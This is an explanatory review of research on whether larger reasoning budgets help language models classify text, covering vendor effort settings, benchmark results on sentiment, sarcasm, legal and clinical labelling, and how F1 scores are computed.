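# Does more reasoning help large language models classify, and when does it stop helping?

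## What is a reasoning budget, and how is classification scored?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them and adds it to the text. Classification means assigning an item one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, sport or business for a news story, or safe or unsafe for a message. For decades, people used specially trained classifiers to do this. Many people now describe the labels to an LLM in a prompt and ask it to choose one.

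Reasoning models generate working before they answer, and a reasoning budget is whatever sets or limits the length of that working. OpenAI introduced its o1-preview model in 2024, and the other leading developers have since offered reasoning models too. OpenAI calls the pieces of the working reasoning tokens and tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands per request. Customers pay for these tokens as output, even though OpenAI hides their text. In Anthropic's Claude app, users choose the budget from a menu. Anthropic tells them that a higher setting gives more thorough responses but takes longer and uses up their allowance sooner.

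### Answering directly and reasoning first

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, a comparison of reasoning methods on five text classification datasets, write the difference down compactly. Call the text x, the label y and the working z. A direct answer goes straight from x to y, and the prediction is the label to which the model gives the highest probability:

ŷ = argmax p(y | x), taken over the labels in the fixed list.

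A model that reasons first generates its working, z, token by token, with each token depending on the text x and the working so far. It then produces the label y from p(y | x, z). The network's parameters can be the same with or without this reasoning, with only the text before the label differing.

The model's written reasoning therefore acts as an extra input. The right label becomes more likely if the reasoning spells out an easily missed negation at the end of a long sentence, or applies a rule from the labelling instructions. Any misreading in the reasoning also affects the label.

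This extra input is also random. Averaged over every working the model might generate, the probability of a label is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over all possible z,

but a single run draws a single z. Suppose that for some ambiguous review 70% of the possible workings lead to "negative" and 30% to "neutral". Three runs in ten will then return "neutral", although nobody has touched the prompt, the model or the review. Developers used to suppress such variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random each draw is. In Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* the company strongly recommends leaving the temperature of its Gemini 3 models at the default of 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse results.

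### The controls

The least precise control over reasoning is an on/off switch. A developer can turn reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash by setting the budget to zero, but Google cautions in *Thinking*, a developer documentation page, that reasoning-style text may still appear in the visible output.

A prompt can also change how much a model reasons. "Think step by step" gets a model with no reasoning mode to write out its working, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. If a model has a reasoning mode, the prompt's wording affects how often the model uses it. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests "Answer directly without deliberating" for turns that need no reasoning, but says the phrase does not reliably work on Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small, fast model.

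A token cap limits roughly how many reasoning tokens a model may generate before it answers. A developer might set it to 10,000, for example. Anthropic describes its cap in *Extended thinking* as a target, not a strict limit. Google calls its cap a soft limit and notes in *Gemini thinking* that a model may exceed it or fall short of it.

A reasoning budget caps the number of tokens a model can use to reason, but the model may use fewer. Google's documentation includes sample code for solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash under a cap of 1,024 tokens, and the example counts beside it are 908 reasoning tokens in one version and 885 in another. Harder problems take more tokens, and Anthropic notes that Claude may stop well before it reaches the cap. If a model uses 200 reasoning tokens to classify a review under a cap of 2,000, it will probably use about 200 under a cap of 20,000, in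 which case the larger cap makes no difference. To interpret a score "at 20,000 tokens", a reader needs to know how many tokens the model used, which all three companies make available with each response.

An effort level is a named setting that replaces a numeric token budget. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On Claude models, effort affects the visible text and any calls to outside tools as well as the reasoning. OpenAI has seven levels, from none to max, but not every model accepts all of them.

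Effort levels with the same name, such as "low" or "medium", are not equivalent across models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and tells customers to run a fresh comparison instead of reusing their old setting. The problem is worse across companies. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), models chose between baskets of prizes at several effort levels, which is a decision task and not text classification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at about the same length on low as on medium, so comparing those two settings hardly tested the effect of a larger budget.

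Two other methods override the model's own stopping point. The first, truncation, cuts the reasoning off at a limit. Commercial services do this by capping the combined length of the reasoning and answer, and OpenAI warns that a request can reach the cap before any answer appears. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. A researcher can still get a label by cutting the reasoning short and then asking the model for one.

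Forced continuation does the reverse. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software inserts a word such as "Wait" to make it continue. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used this method on competition mathematics with budgets of up to 24,000 tokens. The paper introduces the thinking budget as the maximum number of reasoning tokens, but in its experiments the budget is a minimum, enforced by the inserted words. Under a maximum of 8,000 tokens, a model can still stop after 300. A drop in accuracy under a minimum may therefore come from forcing the model to continue, and would not necessarily appear under a maximum.

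### What changed in 2026

Over the past year, the companies have replaced numerical token budgets with named reasoning levels and removed the option to turn reasoning off in their strongest models. Google began the move to named levels in November 2025, when *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced thinking levels and described them as relative guidelines without strict token guarantees. Anthropic followed. It discourages using a token cap with its Claude 4.6 models and says that from version 4.7 onward, a request containing one returns an error. The programmer Simon Willison added Claude Opus 4.7, with its xhigh level, to his software on 16 April (*llm-anthropic 0.25*, Willison, 2026).

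The option to turn reasoning off disappeared more gradually. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did no reasoning unless the developer asked for it; Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists the model's default effort as "none". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now reject that value, according to OpenAI's documentation. Claude Opus 5 let developers disable reasoning at high effort or below, but Anthropic removed that option in the next version, according to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Release notes* date to 9 November, doesn't have the option either. Among Google's fast models, Gemini 3.6 Flash still has a "minimal" level, while the lowest level on 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash is "low". Developers still have more choice with smaller models. On Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, they can disable reasoning unless they choose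 one of the top two effort levels.

Adaptive thinking is always on in the new Claude models, but this doesn't mean that every request gets reasoning, because the model determines for each request whether to reason at all. With the old token cap, Claude reasoned on every request. At low effort today, Anthropic says, it may skip the reasoning on easy inputs. A developer who labels a thousand reviews at low effort may therefore get a mix of direct answers and reasoned ones. Moving to high effort then changes both the share of reviews that get reasoning and the length of that reasoning. A clean comparison between reasoning and direct answers needs a model whose reasoning can be turned fully on or off, which in practice means an older model, a smaller one, or one that researchers run on their own machines.

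The companies tend to recommend little reasoning for classification. OpenAI lists it among the common uses for "none", a setting that is not available on its GPT-6.2 models. Google counts it among easy tasks for which thinking "is not required", such as deciding whether an email asks for a meeting or just provides information. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume classification, with medium effort as the usual starting point. It also warns that max effort on Opus 4.7 can lead to overthinking (longer reasoning that makes results worse) on some tasks that require output in a set format. This guidance to customers proves little by itself, but it shows that the companies do not expect reasoning to help equally on every task.

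### How classification differs from mathematics

One of Google's sample outputs for x² + 4x + 4 = 0 shows why longer reasoning helps with mathematics. The model factors the equation and gets −2, gets −2 again from the quadratic formula, and then substitutes −2 into the original equation to confirm that 4 − 8 + 4 = 0. Either check could have exposed a mistake in the factoring, and substitution would have exposed a wrong answer from any method.

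Nothing comparable exists for the email. Whether "we should catch up some time" counts as asking for a meeting depends on whichever convention the annotators followed. Longer reasoning can produce arguments for either label, but no calculation can settle which is right. Where reasonable annotators disagree, the model may lose a point for a defensible answer.

Guo and colleagues argue more generally that text classification relies more on meaning, context and patterns of word use than on deduction, so step-by-step reasoning suits it less well, especially for subjective tasks such as detecting sentiment or sarcasm. This is plausible, but it probably doesn't apply to every classification task. Assigning diagnosis codes or enforcing content policies often involves written rules with many conditions and exceptions, which a model can work through step by step.

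The number of possible answers also affects scores. Random guessing gets about half the answers right on a balanced two-label test, and almost none on a mathematics contest whose answers run from 0 to 999. Classification scores therefore start higher, which leaves less room for reasoning to improve them. When there are few labels, faulty reasoning can also reach the correct one by luck.

### The scores

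Suppose a model sorts 100 messages, of which 10 are truly unsafe. A confusion matrix counts how its labels line up with the true ones:

| | Model answers "unsafe" | Model answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Truly safe | 6 | 84 | 90 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly, here (6 + 84) / 100 = 90%. Each of the other scores measures performance on one label. For "unsafe", the 6 unsafe messages the model flagged are true positives (TP), the 6 safe messages it flagged are false positives (FP), and the 4 unsafe messages it missed are false negatives (FN).

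Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right: 6 / 12, or 0.50. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe messages that the model caught: 6 / 10, or 0.60. The per-class F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 12 / (12 + 6 + 4) ≈ 0.545.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. For the "safe" class, with 84 true positives, 4 false positives and 6 false negatives, the same formula gives 168 / 178 ≈ 0.944. The false positive rate uses a different denominator from precision, dividing the 6 wrongly flagged messages by all 90 safe ones to give 6.7%.

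Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the per-class scores, (0.545 + 0.944) / 2 ≈ 0.745. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the true labels, which gives 0.1 × 0.545 + 0.9 × 0.944 ≈ 0.904. Macro-F1 is much lower because the model does badly on the rare label, which counts for half of the macro average but only a tenth of the weighted one.

A model that answers "safe" every time also has 90% accuracy. Its weighted F1 is 0.853, which still looks respectable, but its F1 on "unsafe" is zero and its macro-F1 falls to 0.474. So a study of unbalanced labels that reports only accuracy leaves out most of what a reader needs. Guo and colleagues report both accuracy and macro-F1.

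Accuracy can also stay the same while individual labels change. Suppose the first model, given a larger budget, catches 3 of the 4 unsafe messages it had missed but wrongly flags 3 more safe ones. Six messages have changed label (six answer flips), and accuracy is still 90%. Recall on "unsafe" has risen from 0.60 to 0.90, and the false positive rate from 6.7% to 10%.

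## Does turning reasoning on improve classification, and on which tasks?

In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues pooled results from more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought prompting. They found large gains on mathematics and symbolic logic and small ones on most other tasks. Several studies from 2026 tested newer models on classification specifically. Their results are fairly consistent in showing that reasoning adds little when the labels are news topics or the sentiment of film reviews, but they conflict on harder labels.

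### Seven strategies on five datasets

The widest comparison is *TextReasoningBench*, which Guo and colleagues published in March 2026. Its tables cover nine models, though the abstract gives the number as ten. The four small models are GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and the five large ones are GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max. In the main experiment, the prompts contained no labelled examples, and each combination of model, dataset and strategy ran five times at temperature 0.9.

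Two of the datasets have labels that the researchers call objective. AG News sorts news stories into four topics, and TREC-QC sorts 500 short questions into six types by the kind of answer expected, such as a person, a place or a number. The other three datasets have two labels each, which the researchers call subjective. SST-2 has 872 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. SemEval-2018 has 784 tweets, labeled ironic or not. iSarcasmEval has 1,400 tweets, labeled by the people who wrote them.

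The first of the seven strategies is a direct answer, and the second is plain chain-of-thought prompting. Self-consistency generates several independent chains and takes a majority vote. Tree of thoughts branches at each step, scores the partial chains and follows the best, while graph of thoughts also lets branches merge. Bagging of cues collects several short fragments of reasoning, each with a tentative label, and combines them. Long chain-of-thought is a single extended chain in which the model can check and revise its reasoning. The researchers capped it at 2,048 tokens and every other strategy at 512 tokens per call.

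The table gives macro-F1 for direct answers and then for long reasoning. Qwen3-8B is the only small model with results for long reasoning.

| Model | News topics (4 labels) | Question types (6) | Film sentiment (2) | Irony (2) | Sarcasm (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 → 86.3 | 83.6 → 86.0 | 94.0 → 94.9 | 71.5 → 78.2 | 53.7 → 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 → 87.7 | 92.6 → 94.1 | 95.3 → 95.8 | 85.9 → 87.8 | 75.0 → 79.4 |
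| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 → 84.9 | 85.8 → 84.5 | 94.4 → 94.6 | 79.3 → 77.7 | 67.0 → 66.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 84.8 → 87.0 | 88.2 → 87.6 | 94.7 → 93.9 | 71.6 → 80.1 | 56.4 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 → 88.2 | 88.4 → 86.8 | 94.8 → 95.4 | 79.0 → 75.5 | 61.9 → 61.1 |
| Average change, large models | +1.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +2.4 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 → 82.3 | 81.8 → 83.6 | 92.9 → 92.5 | 44.0 → 73.0 | 32.0 → 60.4 |

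DeepSeek-V3.2 gained from reasoning on all five datasets, but GPT-5.2 classified news topics better when it answered directly than with any of the six forms of reasoning. Across the 25 pairings of a large model with a dataset, long reasoning added an average of 1.9 points and plain chain-of-thought added 0.5.

Scores changed much more for small models, both up and down. With plain chain-of-thought, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62.1 to 52.2 on sarcasm and from 82.9 to 71.5 on question types. Gemma-3-4B rose from 28.6 to 47.3 on sarcasm. Tree of thoughts was the least predictable strategy. With it, GPT-4o-mini fell from 82.8 to 48.0 on news topics, but Qwen3-8B reached its best irony score, 78.7.

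Some of the errors look like disputes over the labels. Annotators labelled a news story about an Indian state government setting up wireless internet kiosks as science and technology. The direct answer matched that label, but tree of thoughts changed it to world news. TREC-QC labels "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human", and chain-of-thought changed this to "description", which also fits the question. In other cases the reasoning clearly helped. The direct answer labelled the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" as not ironic, and chain-of-thought correctly labelled it ironic.

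### The sarcasm scores

The largest gains in these results occur where accuracy without reasoning was very low. Gemma-3-4B labelled 28.6% of the sarcasm tweets correctly when answering directly, and Qwen3-8B 32.1%, both far below chance. A model can score that low only by heavily favouring the wrong label.

In the iSarcasmEval test set, 200 of the 1,400 tweets are sarcastic. With that figure, the published accuracy and macro-F1 are enough to reconstruct roughly how many tweets each model called sarcastic:

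| Model | Called sarcastic, direct answer | Called sarcastic, chain-of-thought | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | about 1,190 | about 880 | 28.6 → 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 1,150 | about 720 | 32.0 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 310 | about 800 | 62.1 → 52.2 |

With chain-of-thought, all three models labelled at least half the tweets sarcastic. Gemma and Qwen, which had been labelling nearly everything sarcastic, improved, while Llama, which had been fairly close to the true number, got much worse. Both changes may come from a shift in how readily the models use the label, so they are poor evidence that reasoning helps a small model recognise sarcasm.

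The large models' gains are more convincing. By the same calculation, long reasoning cut DeepSeek-V3.2's false alarms from about 560 to 400, while the model caught slightly more of the sarcastic tweets. Even so, always answering "not sarcastic" would give 85.7% accuracy, though a macro-F1 of only 46. In the whole benchmark, only GPT-5.2 beat that accuracy, with long reasoning (86.5%) and with graph of thoughts (87.4%).

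The tables should be read with some caution because of two oddities. With two labels, macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy if every answer is a valid label. GPT-5.2's direct answers on film sentiment have an accuracy of 94.5% and a macro-F1 of 95.3, so a small share of them were probably not valid labels. Many GPT-5.2 and Gemini cells also show a standard deviation of exactly 0.00. Five independent runs at temperature 0.9 would hardly ever agree that closely, so some of those cells may come from a single run.

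### What the extra tokens bought

Guo and colleagues propose two measures of whether reasoning is worth its cost. Write F for a strategy's macro-F1 and T for the tokens it uses over the whole test set, with F₀ and T₀ for the direct answer. Then

absolute efficiency = F / T

marginal efficiency = (F − F₀) / (T − T₀).

The first measures performance per token overall. The second measures the gain over a direct answer per extra token.

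DeepSeek-V3.2's published efficiency scores on irony imply that it used about 45,000 tokens to answer directly for all 784 tweets and about 710,000 with long reasoning. The 6.7-point gain therefore took about 665,000 extra tokens, or about 100,000 per point. Absolute efficiency, measured as macro-F1 (from 0 to 1) per million tokens, fell from 15.7 to 1.1.

Direct answers had the best absolute efficiency in all 25 pairings of a large model with a dataset, and in 18 of the 20 pairings with a small one. This was nearly inevitable because macro-F1 cannot rise above 1. A model that starts at 0.7 can improve by at most 43%, so any strategy that doubles its tokens will be less efficient. Absolute efficiency also does not measure how much the extra correct labels are worth to the user, and a hospital or a content moderator may gladly pay ten times as much for a few more of them.

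Marginal efficiency is more informative, but its sign is ambiguous. It is negative when a strategy lowers performance and uses more tokens, and also when it raises performance and uses fewer. For example, bagging of cues raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 on film sentiment by almost a point and cut the token count by about a third, which gave a marginal efficiency of −17.2 in the paper's units. The researchers therefore advise reading marginal efficiency together with the change in F1.

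The efficiency scores also show that "long" reasoning on irony averaged about 390 tokens per tweet for GPT-5.2, 700 for Kimi-K2 and 910 for DeepSeek-V3.2, well under the cap of 2,048. The benchmark is therefore evidence about a few hundred tokens of reasoning, not about budgets of 10,000 or more.

Qwen3-Max's lack of improvement is weak evidence against reasoning, because the model hardly reasoned in the long condition. It averaged only about 130 tokens per tweet there, compared with about 220 with plain chain-of-thought. When it classified question types, its "long" answers were 58 tokens and its direct answers were 42.

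Gemini 2.5 Flash probably had the opposite problem, reasoning even when it was meant to answer directly. Its direct answers took about 500 tokens per tweet, roughly ten times as many as those of DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-Max. The model reasons by default, so if the researchers left that setting alone, they compared some reasoning with more reasoning. This is an inference from imperfect counts. The paper's token counts are meant to include both prompt and output, yet Kimi-K2's direct total is about 12 tokens per tweet, fewer than the tweets contain. The counts are therefore safer to compare within one model than between models.

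### Sentiment with two, five and 27 labels

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested reasoning on three datasets with increasing numbers of labels. IMDB film reviews are positive or negative, Amazon product reviews fall on a five-point scale, and GoEmotions has 27 emotions, though the study used only its texts with a single label. They gave the models between 0 and 50 labelled examples and tested 504 configurations in all. They measured performance with ordinary F1 on IMDB and weighted F1 on the other two datasets.

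According to the abstract, reasoning lowers scores by up to 19.9 points when there are two labels and raises them by up to 16.0 points when there are 27. These figures come from separate comparisons, only one of which isolates the effect of reasoning.

Without labelled examples, five reasoning models scored lower than the models they were developed from, by an average of 5.9 points on IMDB, 7.6 on Amazon and about 2 on GoEmotions. Four of the five pairs involve distillation, in which DeepSeek further trained existing Llama and Qwen models on reasoning generated by its R1 model. The fifth pair compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The two models in each pair have different parameters, so the lower scores might reflect the extra training rather than the reasoning.

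One of the five model pairs accounts for most of the average loss on IMDB. DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.9 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0, a drop of 19.9 points. The other four pairs lost 2.4 points on average.

R1's score of 78.0 without examples probably has more to do with the output format than with sentiment. With labelled examples in the prompt, its best score was 99.3, the same as V3's, so it is unlikely to have misread a fifth of the reviews without them. The prompt required a JSON object, a structured format that software can read, and the examples showed R1 exactly what that object should look like. If R1 wrapped its answer in other text or used a different field name, the scoring script may have counted correct judgements as wrong. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were invalid, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

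The pooled figures suggest that the same problem occurs elsewhere. For models without reasoning on IMDB, every individual score in the paper's comparison tables lies between 94.8 and 99.3. Yet the average over all example settings is 91.5, with a standard deviation of 20.8, so a few settings must have scored very low. A formatting failure could produce such a score, as could a prompt that the software cut off because it was too long, since showing a model 20 film reviews does not stop it from telling a good review from a bad one. The paper's pooled result, that reasoning lowers scores by 4.8 points on two-label tasks, includes those settings.

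The other comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and off, which is a much more direct test of whether reasoning helps. The table gives the change in F1, in points, when the model is given no labelled examples.

| Model | IMDB (2 labels) | Amazon (5) | GoEmotions (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3-2B | +0.1 | −10.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.5 | −6.0 | +1.1 |
| Granite 3.3-8B | −0.9 | −2.5 | +2.8 |
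| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 | +6.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 | +4.2 | +6.5 |
| Magistral-24B | +2.1 | +12.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.5 | −0.7 | +6.9 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.3 |

The large loss on two labels disappears, and reasoning makes almost no difference there. The average change on five labels is just as small, but it combines gains and losses of up to 12 points. On 27 emotions, six of the seven models gained. Much of the average gain comes from Magistral-24B, which scored only 22.0 without reasoning, far below the other models. Excluding it lowers the average gain to 2.3 points.

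Huang and Wang also compare each model's best score over all the example settings. By that measure, reasoning lowers average F1 by 0.3 points on IMDB and 3.0 on Amazon, but raises it by 3.4 on GoEmotions. Labelled examples thus replace any benefit from reasoning on Amazon's five-point scale, but not on GoEmotions. Picking the best of seven test scores inflates the results both with and without reasoning, so these averages are less precise than they appear.

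To explain the results, the researchers read the models' outputs. On clearly positive film reviews, the reasoning often focused on a minor complaint, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally led the model to the wrong label. The same focus on small details helped when the task was to choose among 27 emotions, because telling disappointment from sadness, or annoyance from anger, depends on small details of context.

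### Contract clauses

The clearest test so far suggests that law is no better a prospect for reasoning than tweets, even though lawyers apply written rules step by step. In *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, Wardas (2026) had models judge the legality of clauses from German employment contracts, using a dataset that labels each clause valid, unfair or void. Wardas and Matthes (2025), in *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*, had earlier extended the dataset with examination guidelines and the legal sources behind the labels.

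GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, performed best, with a macro-F1 of 0.60. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, did significantly worse. These models differ in much more than reasoning, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that reasoning hurts. Stronger evidence is that performance fell as Wardas raised the reasoning effort. He attributes the decline to ambiguous legal terms, which the models interpreted more broadly and critically the more they reasoned, rather than to misunderstood instructions or gaps in legal knowledge. Once a model has listed everything that could be wrong with a clause, it treats the clause as suspect even if a lawyer would accept it.

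Other legal results are mixed, and most don't isolate the effect of reasoning on classification. *ContractEval* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models that had to find risky passages in commercial contracts, a task closer to extraction than to choosing a label. Reasoning lowered F1 for the 4B, 8B and 14B versions but increased the overlap between the text they extracted and the reference passages. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning. Open-weight reasoning models did worse than mid-sized models without reasoning, but here too the models differ in other ways.

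In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) asked models to sort sentences from US court opinions into six roles, such as fact, issue and conclusion. A chain-of-thought prompt raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 65.4% to 75.9% and that of SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal texts, from 67.4% to 72.8%. It lowered the accuracy of three other models, one of them from 60.1% to 28.8%. Reasoning before answering probably doesn't explain Llama-3-8B's gain, because the prompt asks for each sentence's label before its justification. The justification can't affect the label it follows, though it might influence the labels of later sentences.

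Reasoning may help more with legal writing than with classifying legal text. *BenGER* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-235B on 531 free-text answers about German law. The reasoning version scored 67.3 out of 100 and the non-reasoning version scored 63.3, but the reasoning version cost about 30 times as much per answer. This is only a loose contrast with the clause study, because the task is not classification and Alibaba trained the two versions separately.

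### Clinical grades

Studies comparing the two modes on clinical grading are small. In *Evaluation of the reliability of large language models for ASA-PS classification*, Iwabu, Juri and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to assign 32 heart-surgery patients an ASA physical status, a six-level grade of how ill someone is before an anaesthetic. GPT-5.2 Instant matched the consensus of five specialists in 75.0% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 68.8%. Gemini 3 matched the consensus in 62.5% of cases in its fast mode and 59.4% with high thinking.

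The gaps are two patients for GPT-5.2 and one for Gemini in a single run, which is far too small a difference to rank the modes. However, the two GPT-5.2 modes often assigned different grades. GPT-5.2 Instant put about 20 of the 32 patients in class IV, the most severe grade that any of the models used, while GPT-5.2 Thinking put about 6 there. At least 14 patients therefore received a different grade, although the number of correct answers barely changed. This difference would matter to a surgical team that plans intensive-care beds from these grades.

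Larger clinical studies tend to compare separately trained models instead of turning reasoning on and off in the same model. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* tested how well models chose the hospital specialty a patient should see first, using separately trained ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3. Qwen3-235B scored 69.6% in its ordinary version and 66.7% in its reasoning version, while the smaller Qwen3-30B scored 69.3% and 43.8%. The smaller model's drop of about 25 points may reflect a technical failure as much as bad judgement.

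Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models in two studies of imaging reports. In *Large language model-assisted CAD-RADS classification*, DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking graded heart-scan reports more accurately than ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers warn that the reasoning models were also newer. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that reasoning models detected basic errors in reports with 43% accuracy, against 32% for non-reasoning models. Because both studies compared different models, neither can show what would happen if a hospital switched reasoning on in the model it already uses.

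### Which tasks gain?

Huang and Wang explain their results by the number of labels. More labels mean finer distinctions, which reasoning should help the models make. Their on/off comparison supports this only in part, since the average gain is the same for two labels as for five and rises only at 27. The three datasets also differ in subject, text length and how well the models score. The other large study, by Guo and colleagues, contradicts the explanation more directly. It found the biggest gains on irony and sarcasm, which have two labels, and very little gain on question types, which have six.

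Their preferred explanation is that reasoning helps with subjective tasks. Irony and sarcasm depend on what the writer meant, and reasoning can spell out a clash between the words and the situation. The results on the 27 emotions also fit this explanation, but those on film sentiment do not. Guo and colleagues class film sentiment as subjective, yet long reasoning added an average of 0.3 points for their large models, close to the 0.5 points on IMDB in the sentiment study. Classifying contract clauses also calls for judgement, and more reasoning made the results worse. Reasoning may instead help when the literal wording points to the wrong label, which would explain the small gains on film reviews, where people usually state their opinion directly.

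The evidence that model size matters is stronger, at least within one family. On the 27-emotion task, reasoning added 1.1 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.6 for the 8B version, 6.5 for the 14B and 6.9 for the 32B. The smallest model in that study, Granite 3.3-2B, lost 6.1. Small models seem less able to follow their own reasoning. But gains did not rise with size on the Amazon reviews, where Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points and Qwen3-32B lost 0.7. GPT-5.2 also gained less on irony and sarcasm than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, and it started from much higher scores.

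That suggests the simplest explanation, that the gain from reasoning depends on how much room is left for improvement. Models label film sentiment almost perfectly without reasoning, and some of the remaining error is noise in the labels. The same ceiling appears outside classification. Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes on Performance*, tested GPT-5.2 on 193 multiple-choice questions from a British medical exam, three times in each mode. Instant answered 94.8% correctly and Thinking 97.2%. Judged by the majority of the three attempts, the modes were both right on 183 questions and both wrong on three, so they differed on only seven.

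In Guo and colleagues' results for large models, long reasoning tended to help more when the direct score was lower. The correlation between direct score and gain is about −0.6 over the 25 pairings. The main exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max, which had room to improve on sarcasm but gained nothing, and these are the two models whose token counts cast doubt on the comparison. Without them, the correlation is about −0.95. Dropping exceptions after seeing the results always makes an explanation look stronger, so the second figure is weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with better controls.

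Room for improvement seems to be necessary for a large gain, but it is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B had plenty of room to improve on sarcasm, yet lost ten points when it reasoned. The models in the clause study had even more room, with a best macro-F1 of 0.60, and they got worse the longer they reasoned. Whether reasoning helps depends on why the direct answers are wrong. If the model has overlooked something in the text, such as the joke in a tweet about trousers, writing out the reasoning can help it notice what it missed. If the model has read the clause correctly but applies a different standard for validity from the lawyers who labelled it, it will not discover their standard by reasoning more about the clause, though labelled examples or a written guideline might supply it.

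## What happens as the budget is raised step by step?

A written guideline or a larger reasoning budget might help a model that keeps choosing the wrong label. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested both on the same messages. They gave models either a one-line description of the labels or the full instructions written for human annotators, and raised the reasoning effort level by level under each prompt. For their strongest model, more effort made no measurable difference when the prompt included the full instructions.

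### Three codebooks, five effort levels

Researchers who have people label text usually first write a codebook that explains the setting, defines each label and works through some examples. Çelebi and Penczynski took three codebooks from experimental economics. One is for separating promises from empty talk in 1,494 chat statements from a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. The other two are for grading how many steps ahead a player is thinking. Annotators gave a level from 0 to 3 to 493 messages from a voting game, and a level from 0 to 5 to 851 messages from coordination games, where players do best if their choices fit together.

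Two people labelled each item independently, and the researchers kept only the items on which both agreed. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous messages, where longer reasoning could most easily change a label. The annotators often disagreed about promises. Before they settled their differences, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement only by chance.

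The study tested GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, and two open-weight Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. It used about 703,000 requests between 24 March and 6 April 2026, mostly to test the content, layout and wording of prompts. The GPT models ran at five effort levels (off, low, medium, high and extra-high), while Qwen's reasoning could only be on or off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 does not reason by default, so the study's baseline is also the default setting for customers. Çelebi and Penczynski compared settings with a paired test on the same items and called a difference significant only at p < 0.001.

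Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to extra-high brought no significant gain at any step. The article gives detailed figures for high effort, at which the model used roughly 750 reasoning tokens, about as many as the Qwen models. The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy in per cent. Çelebi and Penczynski published some of these results only as differences, so the accuracies calculated from them may be off by a tenth of a point.

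| What the prompt contained | Effort | Promises (2 labels) | Voting game (4) | Coordination games (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line labels | off | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One-line labels | high | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| Full codebook text | off | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook text | high | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| One-line labels and worked examples | off | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook text and worked examples | off | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

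With one-line labels, high effort raised accuracy by 9.5 points on promises, lowered it by 11.5 on the voting game and raised it by 19.7 on the coordination games. All three changes were significant. With the full codebook text, the corresponding changes were −1.2, +1.2 and 0.0 points, and none was significant. The later steps changed accuracy little, so most of the change with one-line labels probably came from the first step, off to low.

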